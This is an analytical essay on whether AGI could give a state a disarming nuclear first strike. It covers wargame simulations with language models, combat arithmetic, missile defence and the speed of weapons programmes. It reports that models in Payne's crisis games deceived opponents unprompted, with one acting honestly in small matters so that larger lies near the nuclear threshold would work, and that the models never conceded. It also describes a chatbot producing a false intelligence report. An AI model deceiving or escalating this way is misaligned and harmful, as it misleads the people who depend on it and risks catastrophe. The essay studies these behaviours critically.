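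On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action. Both sides moved at the same time. They could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which Payne scored at 1,000 points. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

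The table excludes games that models played against themselves. The last column is the average distance in points between a model's forecast and what its opponent did.

| Model | Won–lost without a deadline | Won–lost with a deadline | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 149 |

The average errors are fairly small, but the models made some of their worst mistakes when the stakes were highest. GPT-5.2 was cautious without a deadline, and its opponents came to predict restraint, but it escalated sharply when it faced defeat at a fixed deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

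On the last turn of another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2 often failed to carry out its threats, and predicted that it would make an all-out conventional effort. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which the simulation's accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini's forecast fitted GPT-5.2's past behaviour well, but GPT-5.2 acted differently because of the deadline.

Human leaders make the same mistake, and no humans played in the study, so it doesn't show whether machines are better or worse than people at predicting an enemy. Payne also built the deadlines into different crisis scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change. Each entry in the table is based on four to eight games, so a few different results would change the figures considerably.

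### Deceiving the enemy

The models in Payne's games also deceived one another without being told to. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time when little was at stake. When it chose actions rated between 200 and 500 points, around the nuclear threshold, it went further than it had announced in 70 percent of cases. Its opponents had these mismatches in memory but failed to adjust.

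Gemini was less selective, matching its words to its actions only half the time, and its opponents soon stopped trusting it. Deception works better if the deceiver is usually honest, as Claude was in minor matters. Double agents have long given their targets true but harmless reports to make a later lie believable.

Claude was deceiving other language models, and experienced officers might or might not have noticed the pattern. Human players do struggle against machines that bluff in games. Good Stratego players randomise a lot to hide their intentions, and Ataraxos did this well enough to beat people who had spent decades learning to read opponents.

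Deception in war also requires a way to get false information to the enemy. The fictitious army that threatened Calais in 1944 depended on radio operators, dummy equipment and agents whom Germany already trusted. A machine could write better scripts for the operators and agents and keep their stories consistent, but it would still need agents who had seemed loyal to the enemy for years. Even without deliberate deception, people might find a machine commander's moves hard to foresee, but its forces would still have to be able to carry them out.

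### Data, judgment and the Chinese ship

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay explain why success in games may not carry over to command. They treat machine learning as an easy way to make predictions, which means using available information to fill in what is missing. A decision also requires suitable data and judgment about which outcomes matter. Armed forces can automate decisions when they have both, as in much of logistics and maintenance. In strategy and command, however, data are scarce or misleading and people disagree about goals. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that easier prediction makes good data and human judgment more valuable, and that enemies will therefore attack both.

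Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) that machine learning generalises from past cases, while a commander has to find the best explanation of a new situation from a few uncertain clues. They say wars are too rare and too different from one another to supply the examples a machine would need.

Both arguments fit a program that has to learn one task from thousands of examples, as AlphaStar did, but they fit general-purpose models less well. Nobody trained the models in Payne's study for his simulation. They read a description of a crisis they had never seen and worked out which actions were more aggressive. OpenAI's Astra models found their way through the Zero Energy network without instructions. Human generals also fight few wars. They learn mostly from books, exercises and other people's experience, and a language model has read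 much of this material.

A shortage of past wars to learn from no longer looks like a decisive obstacle, but a shortage of facts about the current war still does. A machine cannot learn from reading whether the brigade across the river has fuel, and if it reasons well from a false report, it may only make the wrong conclusion more persuasive.

Something like this happened in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) investigated the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The journalist Sam Biddle (2026), commenting on their investigation in The Intercept, wrote in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction.

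*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Because it looked like any other report, readers had little reason to suspect it.

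American aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. Its account rests on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

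In this account, the chatbot supplied a false claim and AI made it look official, but people decided to act on it. Nothing in the account suggests that a machine proposed boarding the ship or gave an order. One source said that the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted. A boarding would have caused a serious crisis, but both governments would have had to make many more decisions before it became a nuclear war.

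A more capable model might have read the cargo list correctly, or at least expressed doubt. The incident still supports Goldfarb and Lindsay on one point, because the machine's quick conclusion was useful only if someone took the time to check it. Different parts of the American military had no common standard for doing so. The AI targeting software used against Iran raises the same problem on a larger scale.

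### Judging what a war is for

In Payne's games, the models could choose from eight kinds of concession, ranging from minor to complete surrender, but they never chose any, even when they were losing badly. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of their choices. When one side took a step at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

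Payne suggests that training may make models reluctant to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game may also have discouraged compromise, since every game ended with a winner. Payne also cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

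Real leaders sometimes do better by conceding. In 1962 the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. A program that scored the crisis by territory or prestige might have counted this as a Soviet defeat, even though both countries survived, which mattered more to their people.

Fearon argues that AGI can't discover the right standard for comparing outcomes when people's interests conflict. He thinks this may matter less in national security than in designing a health system, for example. But a government at war also has to decide how many soldiers' lives a province is worth and how much risk its own cities should bear for an ally, and nobody can settle such questions by calculation alone. In 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, his commander in the Korean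 War, who wanted to extend the war to China. They disagreed more about the war's aims than about how to win battles.

A machine could still help by showing leaders what they would probably have to sacrifice for each goal. If it did this better than human advisers, a government might avoid some hopeless wars. But leaders might give the machine a simple goal, such as ground gained or targets destroyed, because it is easy to measure. The machine might then achieve that goal without achieving what they wanted from the war.

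### How much better reasoning is worth

Even if a machine commander surpassed people at every measurable task, it would still need enough forces to win. Lanchester's square law, which RAND's researchers applied to drones, gives a rough idea of the exchange rate between quality and numbers. Suppose side A has *A* units, each of which destroys *a* enemy units an hour, and side B has *B* units, each of which destroys *b*. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemy units are shooting at it:

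d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*  and  d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

So the difference *aA*² − *bB*² stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive, side A still has units left when side B has none. A side outnumbered two to one therefore needs four times the quality per unit to break even, and a side outnumbered three to one needs nine times.

By this measure, better reasoning helps less than one might expect. If a machine's tactics made every unit 50 percent more effective, 100 units could match about 122 enemy units. A rival could cancel even this remarkable improvement by building about 22 percent more units.

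A clever commander can do better by changing how many units fight at once. Lanchester's example was Admiral Nelson's plan before the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805. Nelson planned for 40 British ships to face 46 French and Spanish ones. If the ships were equally good and all fought together, the British would lose, because 40² (1,600) is less than 46² (2,116). Nelson therefore planned to cut the enemy line and attack the rear half with most of his fleet. In Lanchester's version, 32 British ships fight 23, while the other 8 delay the remaining 23.

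The 32 British ships win with the equivalent of 22.2 left, and the 23 enemy ships that face the other 8 win with 21.6 left. The British then have a slight advantage when the survivors meet. The plan has turned a clear defeat into a narrow victory with the same ships.

The same calculation shows how much planning might achieve. A force outnumbered two to one can break even if it splits the enemy into four equal groups and fights them one at a time. If it is outnumbered three to one, it has to split the enemy into nine. Each extra split requires the enemy to make another mistake or to be too slow to reunite its forces. A human commander who knows that the other side has a better planner can keep their own forces together, although in Ukraine concentrated forces would be a target for drones.

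At Trafalgar, 27 British ships beat 33 without losing one. Under the square law, the British plan alone can't explain such a one-sided result. British crews also fired faster and handled their ships better.

*Military Power* (2004), by the political scientist Stephen Biddle, examines this kind of skill in land warfare. It argues that how armies use their forces often matters more than how many soldiers they have or how good their equipment is. Standard measures of troop numbers and economic strength predicted the winners of 20th-century wars little better than a coin toss. Biddle attributes success in battle to methods that armies developed by 1918 to survive modern firepower. Soldiers spread out, use cover, move in small groups while others fire to pin down the enemy, and combine infantry, armour and artillery. Defenders also hold positions in depth and keep troops in reserve.

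He compares two offensives whose outcomes someone looking only at numbers would have predicted wrongly. In March 1918 the German army used these methods in Operation Michael and broke through British lines with only a modest advantage in numbers. In July 1944 British forces in Operation Goodwood had heavy bomber support and far more tanks than the Germans. But they attacked a deep German defence with their tanks too exposed and too far from their infantry, and failed to break through.

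Biddle also used simulations of a battle from the 1991 Gulf War in which one American cavalry troop destroyed about 30 Iraqi tanks in 23 minutes and lost none of its own. When the simulated Iraqis dug their tanks in properly and posted lookouts, American losses rose sharply, even though the Americans kept all their superior technology, which was devastating mainly against an enemy that made mistakes.

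This seems to favour a machine that could use forces more skilfully than people do, but the skill Biddle describes is spread across thousands of sergeants, drivers and gunners. A machine at headquarters could tell a battalion exactly where to dig, but it couldn't make exhausted conscripts dig deep enough. Armies have had the methods in writing for a century, yet many still fail to use them because training takes years and some governments don't want junior officers who think for themselves.

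Drones may allow better reasoning to improve a whole force instead of one headquarters. Once a program has learned to use cover and coordinate an attack, an army can copy it to every drone it owns overnight. The state with the best software might then gain much of the advantage that Biddle attributes to well-trained armies. It would still need the drones, and its opponent could limit the damage with methods that don't require AI, such as dispersal, deep defences and well-dug positions.

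## From a partial advantage to a disarming strike

Better hacking, surveillance and planning could each weaken a rival's nuclear forces without making it safe to attack them. To escape retaliation, an attacker would need several partial advantages to work together within about half an hour.

Pimpale thinks AI could make a disarming strike possible, and lists six requirements for one. The attacker has to stop the enemy from launching on warning, which means firing before the incoming warheads land. It has to destroy the enemy's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept whatever the enemy still manages to fire. Its leaders also have to overcome the nuclear taboo, the reluctance that has kept every government from using nuclear weapons since 1945. Pimpale argues that these requirements have protected deterrence because meeting them all at scale was too expensive, and that none of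 them is physically impossible.

### The arithmetic of survivors

Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If an attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, at least one launcher survives 63 percent of the time. For a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a success rate *p* for which *p*¹⁰⁰ = 0.99, which is about 0.9999, or one failure in 10,000. Against a larger force, such as Russia's current 198 launchers, a 99 percent success rate gives only a 14 percent chance of destroying them all.

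The attacker can improve its odds by firing several weapons at each launcher. If each weapon has a 90 percent chance of success, two weapons give 99 percent and four give 99.99 percent. But these figures hold only if the weapons fail for separate reasons, and if the attacker is wrong about where the launcher is, all four will miss.

Failures with a common cause greatly change the result. In every row of the table below, the attacker has about a 99 percent chance of destroying any given launcher, and about one launcher survives on average.

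| How failures are linked | Chance that no launcher survives | A bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Each launcher's fate is separate | 37% | Five or more survive, 0.3% of the time |
| There is a 5% chance that an assumption behind the whole plan is wrong | 94% | About 20 survive, 5% of the time |
| Everything works or nothing does | 99% | All 100 survive, 1% of the time |

The middle row uses a success rate of 99.99 percent per launcher if the attacker's assumption is right and 80 percent if it is wrong. The assumption might be that the attacker knows about every tunnel, or that its sensors can recognise the enemy's newest decoys. Linked failures make a clean success more likely and a failed attack much worse. They also limit what extra weapons can achieve. If there is a 5 percent chance that the assumption is wrong, firing more missiles at the same targets can't raise the chance of complete success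 much above 95 percent.

Common causes of failure can also help the attacker, which is part of the appeal of a cyberattack. A single software flaw might disable every launcher of the same model, much as one fault disrupted communication with 50 American missiles in 2010. A state can reduce this risk by using different types of missile, vehicle and radio, but that makes its forces more expensive to maintain.

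### What nobody can test

Percentages like these are very hard to measure. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doesn't see how AGI could reliably estimate a strike's chance of success when nobody can test its thousands of steps together.

Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps that must all work. If each step works 99.99 percent of the time, the plan succeeds about 90 percent of the time, but if each works 99.9 percent of the time, that falls to 37 percent. To be 95 percent confident that a component fails less than once in 10,000 uses, an engineer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. That many tests are feasible for a computer chip but not for a missile. The US Navy has tested its Trident II missile about 200 times since 1989, and even 200 successes in a row would show only that the failure rate was probably below 1.5 percent.

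Real plans include spare parts and backup weapons, so a single failure need not ruin them. Fearon accepts that an attacker could tolerate some minor equipment failures. But backups protect against known kinds of failure. Peacetime tests can't show how the enemy's crews will behave once warheads start landing, and simulations can only include their designers' assumptions about that behaviour.

The lack of testing could also make political leaders doubt an AI system's claims. Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might reasonably doubt it, even if the system was right. Winter-Levy added that acting on such a claim would mean launching hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons.

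### How much retaliation a leader would accept

An attacker might accept an imperfect strike. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, Rodriguez (2026) summarises the guests' view that a 95 percent effective strike would not change the basic situation, because the surviving 5 percent could still do enormous damage. Five percent of China's roughly 600 warheads would be 30.

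Winter-Levy acknowledged that American policy has long rested on a different view, known as damage limitation. Its supporters think that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, so being able to destroy most of an enemy's arsenal is worthwhile. They also argue that this ability makes American threats more believable. Winter-Levy said that how much damage a country finds unacceptable is a political question that depends on the leader and the stakes.

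The 95 percent argument is much weaker when leaders expect to be attacked. Few would choose to lose 30 cities in peacetime, but a leader who believed that the enemy was about to launch 600 warheads might think losing 30 cities was the better outcome. A partial advantage could therefore be most dangerous in a crisis.

Winter-Levy also pointed out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it was the only country with nuclear weapons, from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. He said that its leaders thought the public would not tolerate a preemptive strike, and that they did not want to fight another war or be seen as the aggressor. The monopoly also gave the United States little leverage. During those years, the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

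The comparison has limits, because the United States could not have carried out a disarming strike in those years. It had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948, its bombers would have had to get past Soviet defences, and the Soviet army could have advanced into Western Europe in the meantime. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the United States would have been strongly tempted to strike if it had suddenly acquired modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, before the Soviet Union had diversified its forces.

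A later case is closer to what AGI might offer. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might let the United States destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The US Navy was also tracking most Soviet missile submarines. The United States still did not attack, but we can't tell from this whether moral restraint, fear of failure or the lack of a good reason for war mattered most.

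An attacker might prefer to use its advantage as a threat. Pimpale describes a leading state that builds its forces openly until the rival sees that it can't win and gives in without a fight. The rival can study those forces and prepare, though. Building in secret avoids this, but a secret capability gives no leverage until the state reveals it, and the rival may then refuse to believe in an untested weapon.

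### Catching the survivors

Missile defence is the best answer to the problem of surviving weapons, because an attacker who has it doesn't need to destroy every weapon in the strike. Pimpale writes that it makes the whole scheme viable.

Take a strike that destroys each of 100 launchers with 95 percent probability. By itself it has only a 0.6 percent chance of destroying them all. Now add a shield that stops 95 percent of whatever the survivors fire. If each launcher carries one warhead and all failures are independent, the chance that a particular launcher's warhead gets through is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. The chance that nothing gets through rises to 78 percent:

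(1 − 0.05 × 0.05)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

So two systems that would each be nearly useless alone can achieve a lot together. But they still leave a 22 percent chance of losing at least one city. If each missile carried four warheads and the shield had to stop them separately, the chance of complete safety would fall to 39 percent.

Existing defences fall far short of this standard. Pimpale says that the United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each of 11 warheads, it would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping them all, assuming the enemy used no decoys. These interceptors work while the warheads coast through space, where light decoys travel with them.

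Hitting a missile while its engines are still burning avoids that problem. The rocket is slower and easier to see, and it hasn't yet released its warheads or decoys. But the engines burn for only a few minutes, so the interceptors have to be close by, probably in orbit. Satellites in low orbits keep moving around the earth, so most of them are over the wrong place at any given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors to reliably stop a single North Korean Hwasong-18, and many more for a missile with a faster-burning engine.

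Pimpale proposes about 100,000. At 1,600 per missile, that would be enough to stop about 60 missiles launched together from one area. Russia has about 300 land-based intercontinental missiles, so the shield would fail against an intact force but might stop the missiles left after a first strike. The LessWrong essay similarly considers it doubtful that either a first strike or a shield would be enough alone, but plausible that a shield could stop what remained after a strike had destroyed most of the arsenal.

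A missed submarine would be much harder to defend against. Russian missile submarines carry 16 missiles each, and a crew could fire them all within minutes from the same patch of sea. A shield with a 95 percent chance of stopping each missile would have only a 44 percent chance of stopping all 16. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

AI could help a missile shield predict trajectories and recognise decoys, but it would have to learn from recordings of enemy missile tests. Winter-Levy pointed out that an enemy that knew it was being watched could spoil the data by changing how its warheads and decoys behaved in tests. Decoys are also often cheaper to build than interceptors. Winter-Levy said that the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

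### Whether cost is the only obstacle

Pimpale replies in his AI Frontiers essay that he expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware roughly tenfold by the mid-2030s. He compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it, a measure strategists call the cost-exchange ratio. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender goes bankrupt first. If the interceptor cost $100,000, building a shield would make sense.

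That example depends on a hundredfold fall in price. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor's price down to $1 million, the same as the missile's, and the shield would still need more than one interceptor per missile.

Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to reach by automating office work. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to making and launching their products. If AI eliminated the first two categories, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold fall would also require production costs to drop by about 70 to 80 percent.

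Pimpale answers part of this by noting that much of a component's price covers its supplier's research and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Larger orders would spread development costs over more units. A large fall in price is therefore plausible for electronics, but less so for fuel, metal and launches.

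Lower prices wouldn't satisfy every requirement on Pimpale's list. He thinks accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the nuclear taboo. But leaders may also avoid nuclear weapons because they fear what other states would do once someone had used them, and a smaller warhead doesn't remove that fear.

### Decades of research in a few years

Aschenbrenner's case for a wonder weapon depends on automated scientists doing decades of military research in a few years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes the most detailed case for such a speed-up. They estimate that AI research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent. They argue that once AI effort matches human effort, the combined effort will grow so fast that a century of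 technological progress in a decade is more likely than not.

They expect mathematics and computer science to advance fastest, and fields with slow or expensive experiments to lag. They argue that the slowest fields can't hold back overall progress, because it depends on the average across fields. That may be true of technology as a whole, but a disarming strike needs all its essential parts, and an attacker with excellent software still can't track the launchers if its satellites are unfinished.

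AI research ability is growing quickly. Pimpale assumed that in the early 2030s AI would complete software tasks that take several days. According to the evaluator METR, public models could already complete half of software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours by November 2026, so his timetable for automated design may be too slow.

Design is only part of a weapons programme. Suppose a programme takes ten years, with four for design, two for testing and four for building the weapons and training people to use them. If AI makes design 100 times as fast, the programme still takes just over six years. If AI also halves the other stages, it takes about three. Pimpale acknowledges that even infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. He estimates that a state with a large enough lead would need two to five years to build what it needed.

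Past programmes suggest that such a schedule is ambitious but possible. The United States approved the Polaris submarine missile in December 1956 and sent the first armed submarine on patrol in November 1960, less than four years later. Peacetime programmes are usually slower. The US Navy ordered its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and did not expect to receive it before 2028.

Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors would be a much larger job. SpaceX launched roughly 3,000 Starlink internet satellites in 2025, more than anyone else. At that rate, launching 100,000 interceptors would take over 30 years. If they lasted about five years each, as Starlink satellites do, the owner would have to launch 20,000 a year just to replace old ones. Larger rockets could speed this up, but other countries would see the launches.

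Manufacturing might also grow much faster. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, argue that AI could increase physical output tenfold within a few years just by directing human workers. This assumes that workers become twice as productive, organisations run three times as well, and twice as many people do manual work. Robot factories would come later and might copy themselves about once a year, whereas the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses American government data on what industries buy from one another and also finds that a fully automated economy would double its physical output about once a year.

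If output doubles every year, it grows tenfold in a little over three years. Davidson and Hadshar expect industry to accelerate later and more slowly than AI software. But a government can convert existing factories without waiting for the whole economy to grow. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944. Those factories mostly made existing types of aircraft or close relatives, whereas a disarming strike would also need new kinds of equipment that had to work together.

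Armed forces then have to learn to use the equipment, and they may not trust it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) gives the example of leading Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to better rifles that were already available. Horowitz thinks leading in a technology is less than half of what it takes to turn that technology into military power.

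Software can avoid many of these delays. Winter-Levy pointed out that other states might not see a sudden improvement in analysing existing intelligence, but they would see a country covering the ocean with sensors or building a missile shield. A rival might therefore have years of warning about new hardware but none about the software used to aim it.

### How a threatened state could respond

Winter-Levy sees a race between how fast AI gives one state an advantage and how fast other states adapt. If the other states adapt more slowly, there will be periods when an attack looks unusually promising. The table compares the main responses. The times are rough judgments based on past practice.

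| Response | How soon it could help | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Send launchers and submarines out of their bases | Days to weeks | More accidents, and the enemy may think an attack is coming |
| Adopt launch on warning | Days to months if the state has good warning sensors, otherwise years | Nuclear war after a false alarm |
| Put more warheads on existing missiles | Months to a few years | The enemy does the same, and each missile becomes a more valuable target |
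| Build more launchers, silos or submarines | Several years | An expensive arms race |
| Develop new ways to deliver nuclear weapons | Several years to more than a decade | Weapons that are hard to control or to limit by treaty |

Adding launchers makes it harder to destroy a whole arsenal, while adding warheads helps only if the missiles carrying them survive. If a country goes from 100 hidden launchers to 300, the chance that an attacker with a 99 percent success rate against each one destroys them all falls from 37 to 5 percent. But building launchers takes years, as it did for China's three new silo fields. If Pimpale is right about a breakout in two to five years, a state that relied only on new construction might be too late.

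New means of delivery can take even longer. A Russian television broadcast revealed the design of the Poseidon torpedo in November 2015, and Russia was still testing it in October 2025. Fearon lists other options, including weapons that enter a partial orbit and come down from an unexpected direction, and small nuclear devices that agents smuggle into the enemy's country. He also passes on Andrew Lim's suggestion that states worried about transparent oceans could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia, where enemy ships can't follow them. A smuggled device might be ready sooner than a new missile, but it is meant to prevent war, and its discovery in peacetime could start one.

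Launch on warning is dangerous because warning systems sometimes give false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet system reported an American nuclear attack that wasn't happening. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors so. Missiles that arrive in ten minutes would leave less time for such a judgment. Horowitz notes that AI could give back some of that time by recognising launches faster, but its designers would have to train it largely on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones.

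Horowitz argues that a state's choices will depend mainly on how confident it is in its second-strike forces. A confident state has little reason to put unreliable AI into its warning systems or to build uncrewed nuclear weapons. A state that fears losing its deterrent may accept those risks. He expects Russia, which feels weaker in conventional forces, to be more tempted than the United States, and suggests that North Korea and Pakistan may be too. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) similarly warns that states may integrate AI further because they fear being left behind.

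Horowitz says there is too little evidence yet to test his argument. It fits Russia's interest in Poseidon, but it implies that even unjustified confidence is stabilising. A state that wrongly believes its submarines are safe will take fewer dangerous risks, but it will also be slower to protect them, so an attacker planning in secret would want its rival to have this false confidence.

Analysts also disagree about how much AI a threatened state needs. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time to develop AI and better-protected forces. It argues that China could probably use that time because it has its own AI industry, but that Russia and the smaller nuclear powers could not. They would eventually fall so far behind economically that they lost their independence even without a war. Winter-Levy is less pessimistic about weaker states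 because many ways of protecting launchers are cheap and simple. Still, nuclear weapons don't protect a weak state from every kind of pressure. North Korea, for example, depends on China for food and coal.

Fearon doubts that many leaders would plan a first strike merely because their chances had improved. He thinks a serious crisis would be more dangerous, because each government might fear that the other was about to attack. A state that had adopted launch on warning to protect itself would then have only minutes to decide whether an apparent attack was real.

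## Why these weapons are hard to specify in advance

Nobody has published a description of an AGI wonder weapon detailed enough for an engineer to build it or a defender to test against it. A full description of any weapon has four levels. The effect is the result the owner wants, such as an enemy that can't retaliate. The function is what the weapon does to achieve that result, such as stopping launch orders. The mechanism is how the weapon's hardware or software does this. The performance figures include range, the share of targets destroyed and how often the weapon fails.

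In written testimony quoted by The Washington Times (2025), Mitre describes a "splendid first cyber strike" that "completely disables a retaliatory cyber strike". He doesn't explain how it would work, and he gives no measure of its performance beyond the word "completely".

A military can sometimes specify a machine without knowing how it will work. In December 1907 the US Army invited bids for a flying machine that could carry two people at 40 miles an hour and stay up for an hour. It left the design to the bidders, and in 1909 it bought an aircraft from the Wright brothers after watching it pass the tests. This worked because the army could check the speed and flight time with a stopwatch.

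### A specification with blanks

Suppose an official had to write a similar specification for a cyberattack that prevents nuclear retaliation. The table shows which entries the official could fill in from published work and which would stay blank.

| Entry | What anyone can write now | What stays blank | Could the attacker fill the blank before the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | The enemy can't retaliate with nuclear weapons | How many surviving weapons the attacker would tolerate | Yes, but its leaders may change their minds |
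| Function | Stop launch orders from reaching crews, or stop the weapons from firing | Whether crews would fire without orders | Partly, through spying |
| Targets | Command centres, warning systems, communications and weapons | Which systems exist and which would matter on the day | Partly, through spying |
| Mechanism | Unknown software flaws, corrupted suppliers or recruited insiders | Which flaws or people, and whether they would still be available | Partly, until the enemy changes something |
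| Share disabled | Nearly all | The true percentage | No, because nobody can test the whole attack |
| Duration | Long enough to find and destroy the weapons | Hours, days or weeks | No, because it depends on the enemy's repairs |
| Confidence | High enough for a leader to risk cities | A number based on evidence | No, for the same reasons |
| Enemy's posture | Peacetime habits, as far as they are public | Alert level, backup channels and standing orders on the day | Only roughly, because the enemy can change them |

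The entries also depend on one another. If the enemy sends more submarines to sea, the attack may have to last for weeks instead of an hour, even though the attacker's software hasn't changed. A correct specification could therefore be out of date within a day.

### Methods that nobody can foresee

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. By his own account, quoted in the online article *Vingean uncertainty*, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that authors who tried to extrapolate technology had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

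Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of superintelligence, made this claim more exact. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play just as well by making that move. So its programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built a better player than themselves, but they could still predict that it would usually win.

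In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares this to getting a lift to the airport in a strange city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but confidently expects to arrive, because the driver knows the way and wants to get there. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* says its author would bet their life savings that the chess program AlphaZero would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together, won one.

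*Vingean uncertainty* shows the value of this kind of prediction with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue could make, and RandomBlue picks one at random using those probabilities. The observer is exactly as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but expects RandomBlue to lose. When Deep Blue makes a strange move, it is probably a good one for reasons the observer missed, whereas a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

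This is a good reply to anyone who rejects wonder weapons merely because no one can say how they would work, but it doesn't show that they would work. The prediction that Deep Blue will win depends on its record and on a starting position from which it can win. If the best chess program has only a king left, it can't beat a beginner who has a king and queen. *Vingean uncertainty* makes a similar exception for very simple games, in which people may already know the best play. Fearon and Aschenbrenner disagree about whether a disarming strike is a winnable position.

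According to Steven Adler's review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, distinguishes "easy calls" about where a process ends from "hard calls" about how it gets there. An ice cube in a cup of water will melt, even though no one can follow its molecules. That call is easy because people have watched a lot of ice melt, but no one has watched a superintelligence try to disarm a nuclear power.

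In one way, war is harder to foresee than chess. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows it won't knock the board over. A state with AGI isn't limited to a known set of moves. If it couldn't defeat an enemy's encryption, it might bribe a technician or find a weakness in something nobody had thought of as part of the system.

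How much can be known about these weapons in advance also depends on what kind of intelligence the state has. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would differ in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would produce any human insight. Aschenbrenner's automated scientists are closer to the weak kind. Many of their inventions would probably be things human engineers already want, such as cheaper interceptors and better sensors, and a defender can prepare for those. With the strong kind, people might have no idea how a weapon would work until the machine produced a plan, though they might then be able to understand it.

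### Opponents who adapt

Even when a weapon's mechanism is known, its effectiveness is not fixed if the enemy can respond to it. In July 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped "Window", an early foil chaff, to confuse German radar. On the first night, Britain lost 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5 percent. German engineers then introduced an airborne radar that Window did not blind, and night fighters adopted tactics that relied less on guidance from the ground. On the night of 30 March 1944, Britain lost 95 of the 795 aircraft it sent to Nuremberg, or 12 percent.

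Moonlight and a badly chosen route also contributed to the losses at Nuremberg. Still, if an analyst had written "reduces losses to 1.5 percent" in a specification for Window, the figure would have been misleading eight months later.

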